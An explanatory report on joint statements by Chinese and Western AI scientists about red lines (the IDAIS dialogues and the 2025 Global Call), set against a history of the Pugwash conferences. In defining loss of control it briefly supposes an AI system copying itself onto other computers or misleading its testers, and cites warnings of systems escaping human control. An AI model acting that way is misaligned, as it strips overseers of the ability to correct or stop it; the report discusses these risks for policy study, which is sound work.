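# Joint Statements by Western and Chinese Scientists on AI Red Lines, 2023 to 2026

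## What these statements are and who makes them

Between October 2023 and April 2026, AI researchers from China and the West signed six joint statements on the most serious risks of artificial intelligence and what governments should do about them. Five came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of closed meetings where a small group of computer scientists and governance experts talks for a few days and then signs a common text. The other is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter from September 2025 that former presidents and Nobel laureates also signed. Its signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross.

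None of these texts binds anyone. Their interest lies mostly in the names underneath. Four people convened the first dialogue: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing laureate, joined at the second meeting. Going by the lists on the series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the same eight scholars signed each of the first three statements, and four of them work in China and four in North America. People from the industry have signed too. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance did so in Beijing, and a researcher from the American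 developer Anthropic did so in Venice. (The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.)

### What counts as a red line

A red line is a prohibition on a use, behaviour or capability of AI that holds regardless of the benefit of crossing it. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines similarly define it as a ban on things too dangerous to allow "under any circumstances". The idea is older than AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces it to the laws of war, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. For example, an army that has renounced nerve gas may not use it even when losing a battle, and the promise is valuable only because it holds in such cases.

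The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, which Russell wrote with eight other members of an advisory council, distinguishes bans on how people use AI from bans on how AI systems behave. A ban on a use restricts people, as the European Union's AI Act does when it limits what anyone may do with AI video surveillance. A ban on a behaviour applies to the system, even when a person has asked for something legitimate. For example, an AI assistant must not spy through a webcam, even if that would help with the task. Regulators can usually punish a forbidden use afterwards, as they do other offences. For a forbidden behaviour, they may need to set design requirements so that engineers prevent it before release.

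Capabilities raise a harder problem because the worry is what a model could do in the wrong hands, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the international debate on red lines is largely about capabilities, with the burden on developers to show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities before it reaches the market. The twenty jurisdictions mostly prohibit particular uses, and about half of those prohibitions are in binding law.

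People often confuse red lines with risk thresholds. A company that reaches a threshold can continue once it adds safeguards, whereas a red line rules out continuing even with safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes a promise sixteen AI companies made in May 2024 to define levels of risk that, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The Global Call's organisers blur the distinction when they cite an OpenAI rule as an example of a red line already in use. The rule covers models with a critical level of skill at cyberattack, and it is a strict threshold because OpenAI halts development only until it has specified good enough safeguards.

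A statement of principle is even looser. For example, "AI safety is a global public good" appears in the first IDAIS statement and gave IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) its title. The principle describes what governments should value, but it isn't specific enough for anyone to identify when a government or company broke it, as someone should be able to do with a red line.

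Russell and the other Forum authors wanted red lines to be clear enough to measure, obviously right to nearly everyone, and the same everywhere, but it is doubtful that anyone can draw such lines. They conceded that some of their own examples fail. What counts as useful advice on building a weapon of mass destruction, for instance, depends on what the user already knows and intends. Participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) added that the more exactly someone specifies a line, say as a score on a particular test, the less well it represents the danger it was supposed to stand for. They were split on whether red lines are good policy. One of them, a former researcher at a leading laboratory, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

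### Frontier AI and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing prose, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. The frontier models of October 2023 are far behind today's, so a rule for "frontier AI" covers different systems each year.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. This might happen even if the off switch still works, for example if the system has copied itself onto other computers or misled the people testing it.

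It is not certain that both sides always mean the same thing by the phrase. When President Xi Jinping spoke of loss of control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University series on Chinese technology policy, doubted that he meant what AI safety researchers mean. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal a day earlier had leaned towards something wider, the preservation of human judgment and power in an age of AI. The scientists have been more explicit than the politicians. In the first statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints in English and Chinese, they warned of systems that may "escape human control altogether". (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley.)

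### Why governments let private experts do the talking

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In track one, officials speak for their governments. In track two, all the participants are private experts. Track 1.5 includes both officials and private experts, and the officials usually attend in a personal capacity.

Unofficial talks let both governments learn something about what the other might accept without either making an offer. A diplomat who suggests a concession has partly made it, but if a professor suggests the same thing and it is badly received, the professor's government can truthfully say it never proposed anything. Scientists have the added advantage that many of their disagreements are about facts, which evidence can settle. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) makes this case for AI, arguing that talks between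 scientists can take some of the politics out of the subject and improve the shared understanding of the science. The drawback is that the participants cannot promise anything. Scientists whose institutes depend on the state are also not fully independent of it, and this is more true in China than in the United States.

The people behind IDAIS deliberately borrowed from this tradition. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) used the literature on track-two diplomacy to advise the organisers of such meetings. The paper came out on 31 October 2023, the day of the first IDAIS statement. Fynn Heide also signed that statement and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum.

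The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, classifies the first two IDAIS statements as track two, or unofficial, diplomacy in its *Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. That is roughly right, though officials were sometimes involved. The scientists met senior Chinese officials after their own discussions in Beijing and Shanghai, and an executive of Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator signed in Venice. The ITU also says such statements have "informed" later official negotiations, which could mean anything from borrowed wording to an unread briefing note.

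### How experts without power might matter

Political scientists have two ideas about how people who hold no public office change what states do. One is the epistemic community, a term that Peter Haas made standard in 1992 for a network of recognised experts who agree on what causes a problem, what counts as evidence and, broadly, what to do. The network has influence because policymakers lack its knowledge. A minister who does not know why the ozone layer is thinning has to ask someone, and if the experts in every capital give the same answer, policies start to converge before any treaty exists.

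The other is the norm entrepreneur, someone who campaigns for a new standard of conduct. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in 1998 how such campaigns succeed. Campaigners win over a few states at first, and gradually more, until enough have joined that the rest go along, partly to avoid standing out. The usual example is Henry Dunant, whose campaign for wounded soldiers led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention.

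The IDAIS meetings look more like an epistemic community and the Global Call more like a norm campaign, but all four IDAIS conveners signed the Global Call. The two roles conflict slightly, since a minister may discount advice from an expert who is also campaigning. It is also unclear how much of the field these scientists speak for, given how divided other AI researchers are about red lines.

Still, there is some evidence that ideas spread this way. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, described the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association as a victory for a group of Chinese "policy entrepreneurs" who had long warned of catastrophic risks. It said that ideas about AI safety from abroad had gained support in a very different political system without a treaty. Carnegie added that the association's influence within China was still unproven.

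### Why the United States and China matter most

Any country can enforce a ban on a use of AI within its own borders. If Brazil forbids its police to scan the faces in a crowd, Brazilian courts can make them comply. But Brazil can do very little about a model being trained in California or Hangzhou. A ban on a capability works only where the developers are, and the most advanced developers are in the United States and China. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models of late 2026. Chinese developers are some months behind, but they make the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. No government can recall such a model after its release, so restraint in one country does limited good without restraint in the other.

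The signatories of the 2026 London statement also gave leading AI jurisdictions "a particular responsibility for coordination" and named the United States and China first. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The two governments are not easy to coordinate, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* finds that they are growing further apart.

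### The six statements

| Statement | Date | Place | Organisers | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 (released on the 31st) | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | CHAI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Register powerful models; shut down any that cross a red line |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace, Beijing | FAR.AI, Safe AI Forum | Five specific red lines |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci, Venice | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
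| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety checks against deceptive AI; red lines that outsiders can verify |
| Global Call | 22 September 2025 | United Nations, New York | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, CHAI | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society, London | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |

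FAR.AI is a non-profit that does research on AI safety. Over the same years governments held their own series of AI summits, and the scientists timed the Oxford statement to appear just before the first of them:

- Bletchley Park, November 2023: the governments present commissioned a scientific review, now in its 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
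- Seoul, May 2024: sixteen companies made their promise about risk thresholds.
- Paris, February 2025: the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration.
- Delhi, February 2026: the series went to the global South for the first time.

### The comparison with Pugwash

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing text, the scientists recalled that scientists and governments had worked together during the Cold War to help avert a nuclear catastrophe, and argued that humanity has to do so again. Later that year, Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compared the dialogues to the manifesto against nuclear war that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955, and to the first Pugwash conference, which followed in 1957. The Pugwash meetings have since brought together scientists from both nuclear blocs, and many people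 credit them with a part in Cold War arms control.

The flattering suggestion that these scientists do for AI what Pugwash did for nuclear weapons could be right, but so far it has come largely from people with a stake in it. Noema, which has made the comparison, is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue.

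## How the Pugwash conferences worked between the nuclear blocs

### The manifesto and the first meeting

Pugwash began with a news conference. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read reporters in London a warning about nuclear war that eleven people had signed, nine of them Nobel laureates. Signing it was among the last public acts of Albert Einstein, who had died in April, according to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). The United States had first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the signatories believed that the new weapon endangered the human race. They asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and scientists to "assemble in conference". (Accounts differ even on the venue. Spaulding (2025), in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, gives Caxton Hall, while others give the Guildhall.)

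The Russell-Einstein Manifesto owed most to two men with opposing politics. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes Russell as a staunch anti-communist and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie as an open communist. Only one signatory, Leopold Infeld of Poland, came from the Eastern bloc. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, political balance remained the organisers' most perplexing problem when they planned the conference.

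The organisers first planned to meet in India, but the Suez crisis of 1956 prevented this. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, then paid for a meeting at his country lodge in the Nova Scotia fishing village of Pugwash. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis had also offered money. Each man wanted to dictate the location, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's 2019 summary of a literature review by the historian Paul Rubinson.

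Twenty-two people attended the first conference in July 1957. By the organisation's count, quoted in SourceWatch's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, seven were from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and three from Japan, though Kraft and Sachse count four from the Soviet Union. Britain and Canada had two participants each, and Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland had one each. The Chinese participant was the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, whose name appears as Chou Pei Yuan among the twenty under the closing statement (Thinkers Lodge, 1957). China's relations with Moscow strongly affected how far it took part later.

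According to McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference*, Russell did not attend but sent a recorded message, which the organisers played to the delegates. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on the first atomic bomb, did attend. That August, he wrote about the meeting and emphasised the informal conversations, in which a man could answer with a frown or a smile without having to say anything (*Leo Szilard*).

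### Working rules

In December 1957 the organisers set up a Continuing Committee of five: Russell, the British physicists Cecil Powell and Joseph Rotblat, the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch and the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. Kraft and Sachse find that the committee controlled every aspect of Pugwash in the early years. It chose the venues, the programme and the guests, who were often invited on a colleague's recommendation. Pugwash had no formal membership, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another the next.

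A conference usually lasted three to five days in a good hotel. Delegates read one another's papers beforehand, debated them in plenary sessions and then went to concerts and picnics together. They could use what they heard but could not attribute it to anyone. The committee also reserved small rooms for unscheduled conversations. By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

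Participants attended as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", in Rotblat's words. The organisers hoped that they would therefore speak more candidly than diplomats could, and that their standing at home would help the ideas spread. According to the reference article *Pugwash Conferences*, insights from the discussions tended to reach the right level of government quickly because so many participants were eminent.

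Participants took the secrecy seriously. Donald Brennan, an American strategist, wrote up two conferences in September 1962 and showed his notes to a few colleagues. The following May he let a slightly wider circle see them, as *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963), but he still marked them private and asked readers not to reproduce them.

### Delegates and their governments

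Communist governments sent delegates they considered politically reliable to the Pugwash conferences, briefing them before each one and debriefing them afterwards. According to Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a 2022 case study that checks the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, one Soviet participant was a KGB agent who may have reported directly to the leadership. The Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda, and the Western organisers knew this.

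Western scientists, by contrast, could criticise their governments freely, but officials in Washington and London often suspected them of being naive or worse, and did not have to listen. In what Evangelista calls the "paradox of state strength", scientists in a dictatorship have less freedom to dissent, but those the regime trusts are closer to the few people who make decisions. This was partly an advantage for Pugwash, because delegates who answered to the Kremlin could also carry arguments back to it.

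The committee worked hard to look neutral. It recruited Western scientists from across the political spectrum and avoided the word "peace", which many in the West took for Soviet propaganda. The American group also eventually broke with Eaton, who had befriended the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The break hurt the group's finances. Open Philanthropy reports that the Americans thought they needed $50,000 for 1963 and that in most years they managed on about half that amount.

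Western governments became more interested after a conference in Moscow in 1960, and people close to them began to attend, including Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner from the United States and Solly Zuckerman from Britain. They still came as individuals, but their hosts could reasonably assume that somebody in Washington or London would hear what was said.

### The test ban and the "black boxes"

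By 1962 the nuclear powers had been arguing for years about a treaty to end nuclear tests, and the sticking point was underground explosions. Distant instruments could detect the tremor from a buried bomb but could not always distinguish it from a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union regarded them as potential spies.

At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement proposing a technical way to detect nuclear tests with fewer on-site inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each country would have a large network of unmanned stations with sealed recording equipment, soon known as black boxes. An international authority would periodically collect the boxes and read the records. The stations would be in earthquake-prone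 regions, where they could help most in telling earthquakes from bombs. Fewer tremors would remain unexplained, so inspectors would have fewer reasons to visit. The United States had earlier suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to staffed ones.

The proposal to use the boxes reached heads of government within weeks. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament in November that the boxes might reduce the number of unidentified events but would not remove the need for verification, according to Hansard (1962). On 19 December Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy. He proposed three stations on Soviet territory and accepted the principle of on-site inspection.

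Khrushchev also described the black boxes as a British proposal to which the United States had agreed. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied on 28 December that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal. He wrote that none of the American signatories had represented the government or consulted responsible officials, and that none was a seismologist. He added that their agreement meant only that the idea deserved further study.

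Kennedy's government had since studied the proposal and found its three sites badly chosen because they were all outside the most active earthquake zones. Stations there would detect more tremors, but Kennedy doubted they would do much to identify which were earthquakes. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent, though he thought stations in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might replace some of them. He also wanted observers to visit the stations with portable seismometers.

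The harder disagreement was over how many inspections each side could make in a year. The Americans had lowered their demand from between twelve and twenty to between eight and ten. Khrushchev had understood that they might accept between two and four, but the American negotiator denied having said so. On 7 January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations but would not go above two or three inspections. Officials met that month, and the U.S. State Department lists a conversation on 16 January about both inspections and automatic stations. The United States eventually lowered its demand to seven (Brac 1984, *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*), and the Soviet Union stayed at three.

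Neither side would compromise on how to monitor underground nuclear tests, so the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left them legal. It prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

The black boxes were neither a clear success nor a clear failure. In under four months, six private individuals had put a technical idea into the correspondence between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Khrushchev moved two stations because of the exchange that followed. But the treaty did not include black boxes, because the negotiators reached agreement by dropping the problem the boxes were meant to solve. The episode also showed that in unofficial talks a government can mistake a private person's suggestion for a concession by the other side. Secrecy made such mistakes difficult to correct in public. When Kissinger disputed Russell's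 account of the scheme in the *New York Times*, Rotblat had to ask the editor for permission to set out the facts while respecting the rule on public comment, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117635*.

### Missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) shoots down incoming missiles. In the early 1960s some American scientists and strategists came to believe that ABMs were dangerous, even though they seem to protect people without threatening anyone.

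Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, explained the arithmetic behind part of their case in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina, 1986*. If an enemy has a hundred bombers with ordinary bombs and the defenders shoot down a tenth of them on every raid, the second raid has ninety bombers and the third has eighty-one, so the damage is bad but limited. If the bombers carry nuclear weapons, a single one that gets through can destroy a city, so a defence that stops most of them is nearly useless to the people below.

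But the other side's military planners cannot assume that a missile defence would be useless. They have to worry that it would weaken their retaliation, and the cheapest remedy is to build more missiles. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann added that defences make a crisis more dangerous. No system could stop a full Soviet or American arsenal, but one might stop the missiles that survived a surprise attack. If both sides have defences, whoever strikes first gains an advantage, and each side knows that the other is aware of this.

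In January 1964, Gell-Mann, Ruina and Carl Kaysen, a former White House official, took a paper arguing against missile defence to a Pugwash conference in India. As a courtesy, they showed it to the Soviet delegation first. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the delegation. Gell-Mann recalled in Web of Stories' *Meeting Millionshchikov*, recorded in 1997, that Millionshchikov sat through breakfast in silence and then called the paper "completely crazy". Millionshchikov told them that people stopped him in the streets of Moscow to ask for protection from American missiles. By Gell-Mann's account, the Americans tried not to laugh too loudly when he said that a government that refused it would not get a single vote at the next election.

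Some months later, Gell-Mann was at a physics meeting in Dubna, north of Moscow, where Millionshchikov had no obvious business. Millionshchikov joined him in the cafeteria, reminded him of the paper, told him that it was "not so crazy", and then left for Moscow. Gell-Mann told Web of Stories that Millionshchikov had apparently made the trip just to deliver this message.

Millionshchikov had met other Americans in between, at smaller meetings. Rani, following Evangelista, traces his change of mind to these meetings and cites two American scientists who saw him before and after. The full conferences were probably too short and formal to change his mind on their own, but the scientists had got to know each other there. When the first conference met in 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to talk about nuclear policy. By the mid-1960s they also had a bilateral study group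 on disarmament, which had grown out of Pugwash.

The scientists then had to get the argument to politicians. Soviet participants had personal and institutional links to party leader Leonid Brezhnev, premier Alexei Kosygin, and the commission that handled arms control. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official argued against them, and their disagreement attracted the leaders' attention. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the bilateral group.

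But in 1967 Premier Kosygin himself was unconvinced. In London in February, British ministers told him that large ABM deployments would cause concern (National Security Archive, 1967). In June he met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, where Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained over lunch why defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, the American record, records that he was still "shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Kosygin thought this was a commercial way to look at the problem.

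Kosygin's objection was much the same as the one Millionshchikov had raised at breakfast three years earlier. Either the scientists had not yet put their case to him or it had not persuaded him. Pugwash therefore cannot have convinced the Soviet leadership in 1964, though the scientists may still have influenced what came later.

The Vietnam War and the 1968 Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed formal talks. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. It limited each side to two defensive sites, one around the capital and one around a missile field, so neither could defend its whole territory. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

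### How much credit the scientists deserve

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the fullest case for Pugwash's influence. He argues that Soviet scientists learned the argument against missile defence from Americans and carried it to leaders who had no decisive reason of their own to give up ABMs. The physicist von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government. Emanuel Adler (1992) called Pugwash a "switchboard" through which experts made and kept connections. In his account, though, the idea came from a community of experts inside the United States, and it became the basis of the treaty because the American government adopted it and negotiated from it. That gives Pugwash a smaller part, as one of the ways an American theory reached Moscow.

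Much of the testimony comes from people who were involved. The Pugwash Newsletter (July 1964) expressed "little doubt" that discussions of disarmament had inspired a Soviet proposal at the United Nations. Rotblat, interviewed in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, remembered Millionshchikov as a very powerful figure. In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, Gell-Mann misremembers the Glassboro summit as taking place in 1965, two years too early, which makes the scientists' ideas appear to have reached the politicians sooner than they did.

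Rani examined each step of the argument and found strong evidence that meetings changed Soviet scientists' minds, but only weak evidence that the scientists then changed their government's position, and very little that they appealed to the leaders directly. The Americans already had the idea when they arrived, so it did not originate at Pugwash.

There are several other explanations for the Soviet decision, and they don't exclude one another:

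- Soviet leaders may have concluded that ABMs would not work. In that case a treaty cost them almost nothing.
- Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control agreement of some kind to improve relations with Washington.
- They could have learned the argument from American officials. McNamara made it to Kosygin's face, and Johnson pressed Moscow for a strategic arms agreement during his last two years in office, according to the U.S. State Department.
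- Soviet nuclear strategy was moving during the 1960s from striking first in a crisis towards deterrence, largely at the military's own prompting. Leaders who accept deterrence have less use for missile defences.

An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences explains the treaties of 1963, 1968 and 1972 largely by the superpowers' shared anxieties, including unrest in both blocs over the cost of the Cold War. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) says the ABM Treaty succeeded because it served people who wanted disarmament, people who wanted stability and people who wanted an advantage over the other side. On that reading, the scientists' argument about stability was one of several reasons to sign, and not everyone who signed needed to believe it.

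Rani thinks two possibilities are about equally likely: Soviet advisers had all given up on the technology, so the scientists made no difference, or enough optimism remained for the scientists' warnings to be crucial. That seems a fair summary of the evidence, and it is much weaker than the usual claim that Pugwash brought about the treaty.

Archival research on the Soviet delegation also raises the question of how independent its scientists were. If Moscow chose and instructed them, some of what looked like persuasion could have been the government testing a position through people it could disown. But according to the historian Fabian Lüscher, whose work Rani uses, as do Kraft and Sachse, Soviet delegates had to stay close enough to the official line to keep their places and far enough from it to convince Westerners that they wanted a compromise. The state's control over them had loosened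 by the time missile defence came up, and the public disagreement of 1967 suggests that they were not all repeating an official position.

The records may never settle how much Pugwash influenced governments. The committee's minutes are cursory, its members preferred to do sensitive business in person or by telephone, and many government files are still classified. Kraft and Sachse suggest that historians should worry less about influence in the narrow sense and treat the survival of Pugwash as a sign that governments found it useful. Survival is weak evidence, though, since organisations can last for decades on prestige. Bernd Kubbig (1998), who called the scientists "icebreakers", is more careful, writing that the sources show both that the conferences mattered as a forum and that this forum had limits.

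How much the ABM Treaty achieved is also debatable. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and Rani doubts it would have grown much faster without the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American advocacy institute, disputes the premise that defences drive an arms race at all. Rani still values the treaty because it was part of the first bilateral arms control agreement between the superpowers and made later ones easier to negotiate.

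The Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 1995 Peace Prize jointly to Pugwash and Rotblat for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international politics. Supporters had nominated Pugwash twice in the 1960s without success. According to Rubinson's review, Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. This is some of the best testimony to the conferences' influence, although a compliment between laureates is weaker evidence than a document from the time.

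### Six tests for a successor

The history suggests six things to look for in any later group of scientists that claims the same role.

| Test | What a successor would have to show | How Pugwash did |
|---|---|---|
| Access to decision-makers on both sides | Participants can put an idea to the people who decide, in each capital | Good in Moscow; poor in Washington and London until about 1960 |
| Technical proposals that states can use | Negotiators can take up a specific measure and argue about its details | Good: both leaders bargained over the black boxes, and limits on ABMs became a treaty |
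| Independence from governments | Participants can contradict their own government and still come back | Good in the West; partial in the Soviet bloc |
| Confidentiality | People can change their minds without reading about it in a newspaper | Good |
| Continuity over years | The same people meet repeatedly, including when relations are bad | Good: regular conferences since 1957, with smaller meetings in between |
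| A documented effect on an agreement | Records trace an idea from a meeting to a text that governments signed | Partial: the persuasion is well attested, the effect on Soviet leaders is not |

No group is likely to do well on all six, because some of them conflict. The Soviet delegates had access to the Kremlin largely because they were not independent of it. Confidentiality allowed participants to speak frankly but left historians with few records.

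The last test also takes the longest. The ABM Treaty came fifteen years after the first conference, and scholars such as Adler, Kubbig and Evangelista began to work out what the scientists had contributed only about twenty years after that. A young group could pass the other five tests and have no results yet on this one.

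## The first dialogue at Ditchley Park near Oxford, October 2023

More than twenty AI scientists and governance experts from China, North America and Europe met at Ditchley Park in Oxfordshire for the first dialogue from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR. They released their statement on 31 October, the day before Britain opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Noema mistakenly places the dialogue at Bletchley, and the series' own website lists it under 31 October, the date the statement was released.

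### Conveners, organisers and money

Four scientists convened the dialogue. Yoshua Bengio is a founder of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and Stuart Russell wrote the standard AI textbook. Andrew Yao, a theoretical computer scientist, and Ya-Qin Zhang each run an institute at Tsinghua University. In CHAI's press release, Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research and Yao called for global cooperation. The two Westerners were blunter. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before training a system, and Russell said that if they could not, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

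FAR.AI says in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that it organised and ran the meeting with Russell's centre, CHAI, and the Ditchley Foundation. The Ditchley Foundation was a slightly odd host for Chinese guests because it exists to renew "democratic societies, states and alliances". Guest and colleagues recommend holding such meetings somewhere more neutral, like Singapore or Switzerland.

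Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop the dialogue and then founded the Safe AI Forum to continue the series, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum began as a "fiscally sponsored" project, meaning that an existing charity, in this case FAR.AI, receives and manages the money until the project has its own charitable status. FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that the forum had fully separated from it. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, who had signed the Oxford statement, joined the forum's board.

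The organisers did not name a funder when they announced the Ditchley meeting. Later money is easier to trace:

- Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the Safe AI Forum, totalling $1,167,513, for its work on AI policy.
- Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype, gave $500,000 for the dialogues in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*.
- The Packard Foundation gave $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

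Guest and colleagues recommend donors who are neither hawkish nor dovish towards the countries taking part. They cite the donor Cyrus Eaton as a warning, because his sympathies damaged Pugwash's credibility in the United States. The dialogue's donors seem to fit that advice, but they are less neutral on AI. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn both fund a good deal of work on catastrophic AI risk, so a sceptic could fairly say that much of the money comes from people who were already worried.

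### How a dialogue runs

The organisers have described the later meetings in more detail than the first. In each, the scientists hold closed sessions on research and regulation, write and sign a short statement, and then take it to people with more power. In Beijing, they spent the first day on the discussion and the statement, and presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that policy experts and former heads of state joined the latter part of the Venice meeting.

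The first dialogue does not seem to have been followed by a meeting with officials. The organisers reported none, so the statement had to reach governments through the press and through participants who also went to the Bletchley summit.

A paper by Guest and two colleagues, including Heide, gives some idea of how the organisers thought the closed sessions should work, though it is advice rather than a record of Ditchley. As at Pugwash, nobody may reveal who said what. If the group is deadlocked, the facilitators split it into smaller ones. Translators and an agreed glossary help, because otherwise people can argue for hours about a word. Guest and colleagues also advise against dwelling on military uses of AI, which encourage each side to think about beating the other, and against sharing technical details that would help anyone build more powerful systems.

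At the end, nineteen people signed the statement. Tsinghua AIR says that only some of the participants signed, and the organisers did not publish the names of the others. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the text, or their employers may not have wanted them to sign it.

It is also hard to tell how much officials use the statements. After the Venice meeting, Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used them as a reference for policy and regulation. Zhang would be in a good position to know, but is also a convener and did not name any specific policy.

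### What the statement asks for

The English text has fewer than 500 words. Before making its requests, it warns that people can easily bypass the safety filters on current models, that AI may soon help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems may escape human control.

**Registration.** The scientists said governments should require people to register any model above a certain level of capability when they create, sell or use it. They wanted governments to be able to see risks coming, which governments could not do at the time. But they did not say what the level should be, and capability is hard to regulate in advance because a developer knows roughly how much computing power a model will need before training it, but can only measure what the model can do afterwards. The duty also covers open-source copies and derivatives so, read literally, it would require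 everyone who downloads and modifies a powerful open-weight model to register the result. The scientists also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents.

The statement says that independent auditors should check how safe a frontier model is and how well its developer protects it from theft. Developers should also give the authorities their risk assessments and predict how their systems will behave, both in outside tests and after release. Comparing these predictions with the results would show regulators how well a developer understands its own model. For example, a company might predict that its model cannot break into a computer network, and auditors might then see it do so.

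If a system crosses a red line, its operators must terminate it immediately, along with every copy. A company may run many copies of a model in several countries, so somebody has to know where they all are, and governments have to cooperate to shut them down. Registration would help with this, but not much with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The scientists did not explain how anyone would terminate those copies.

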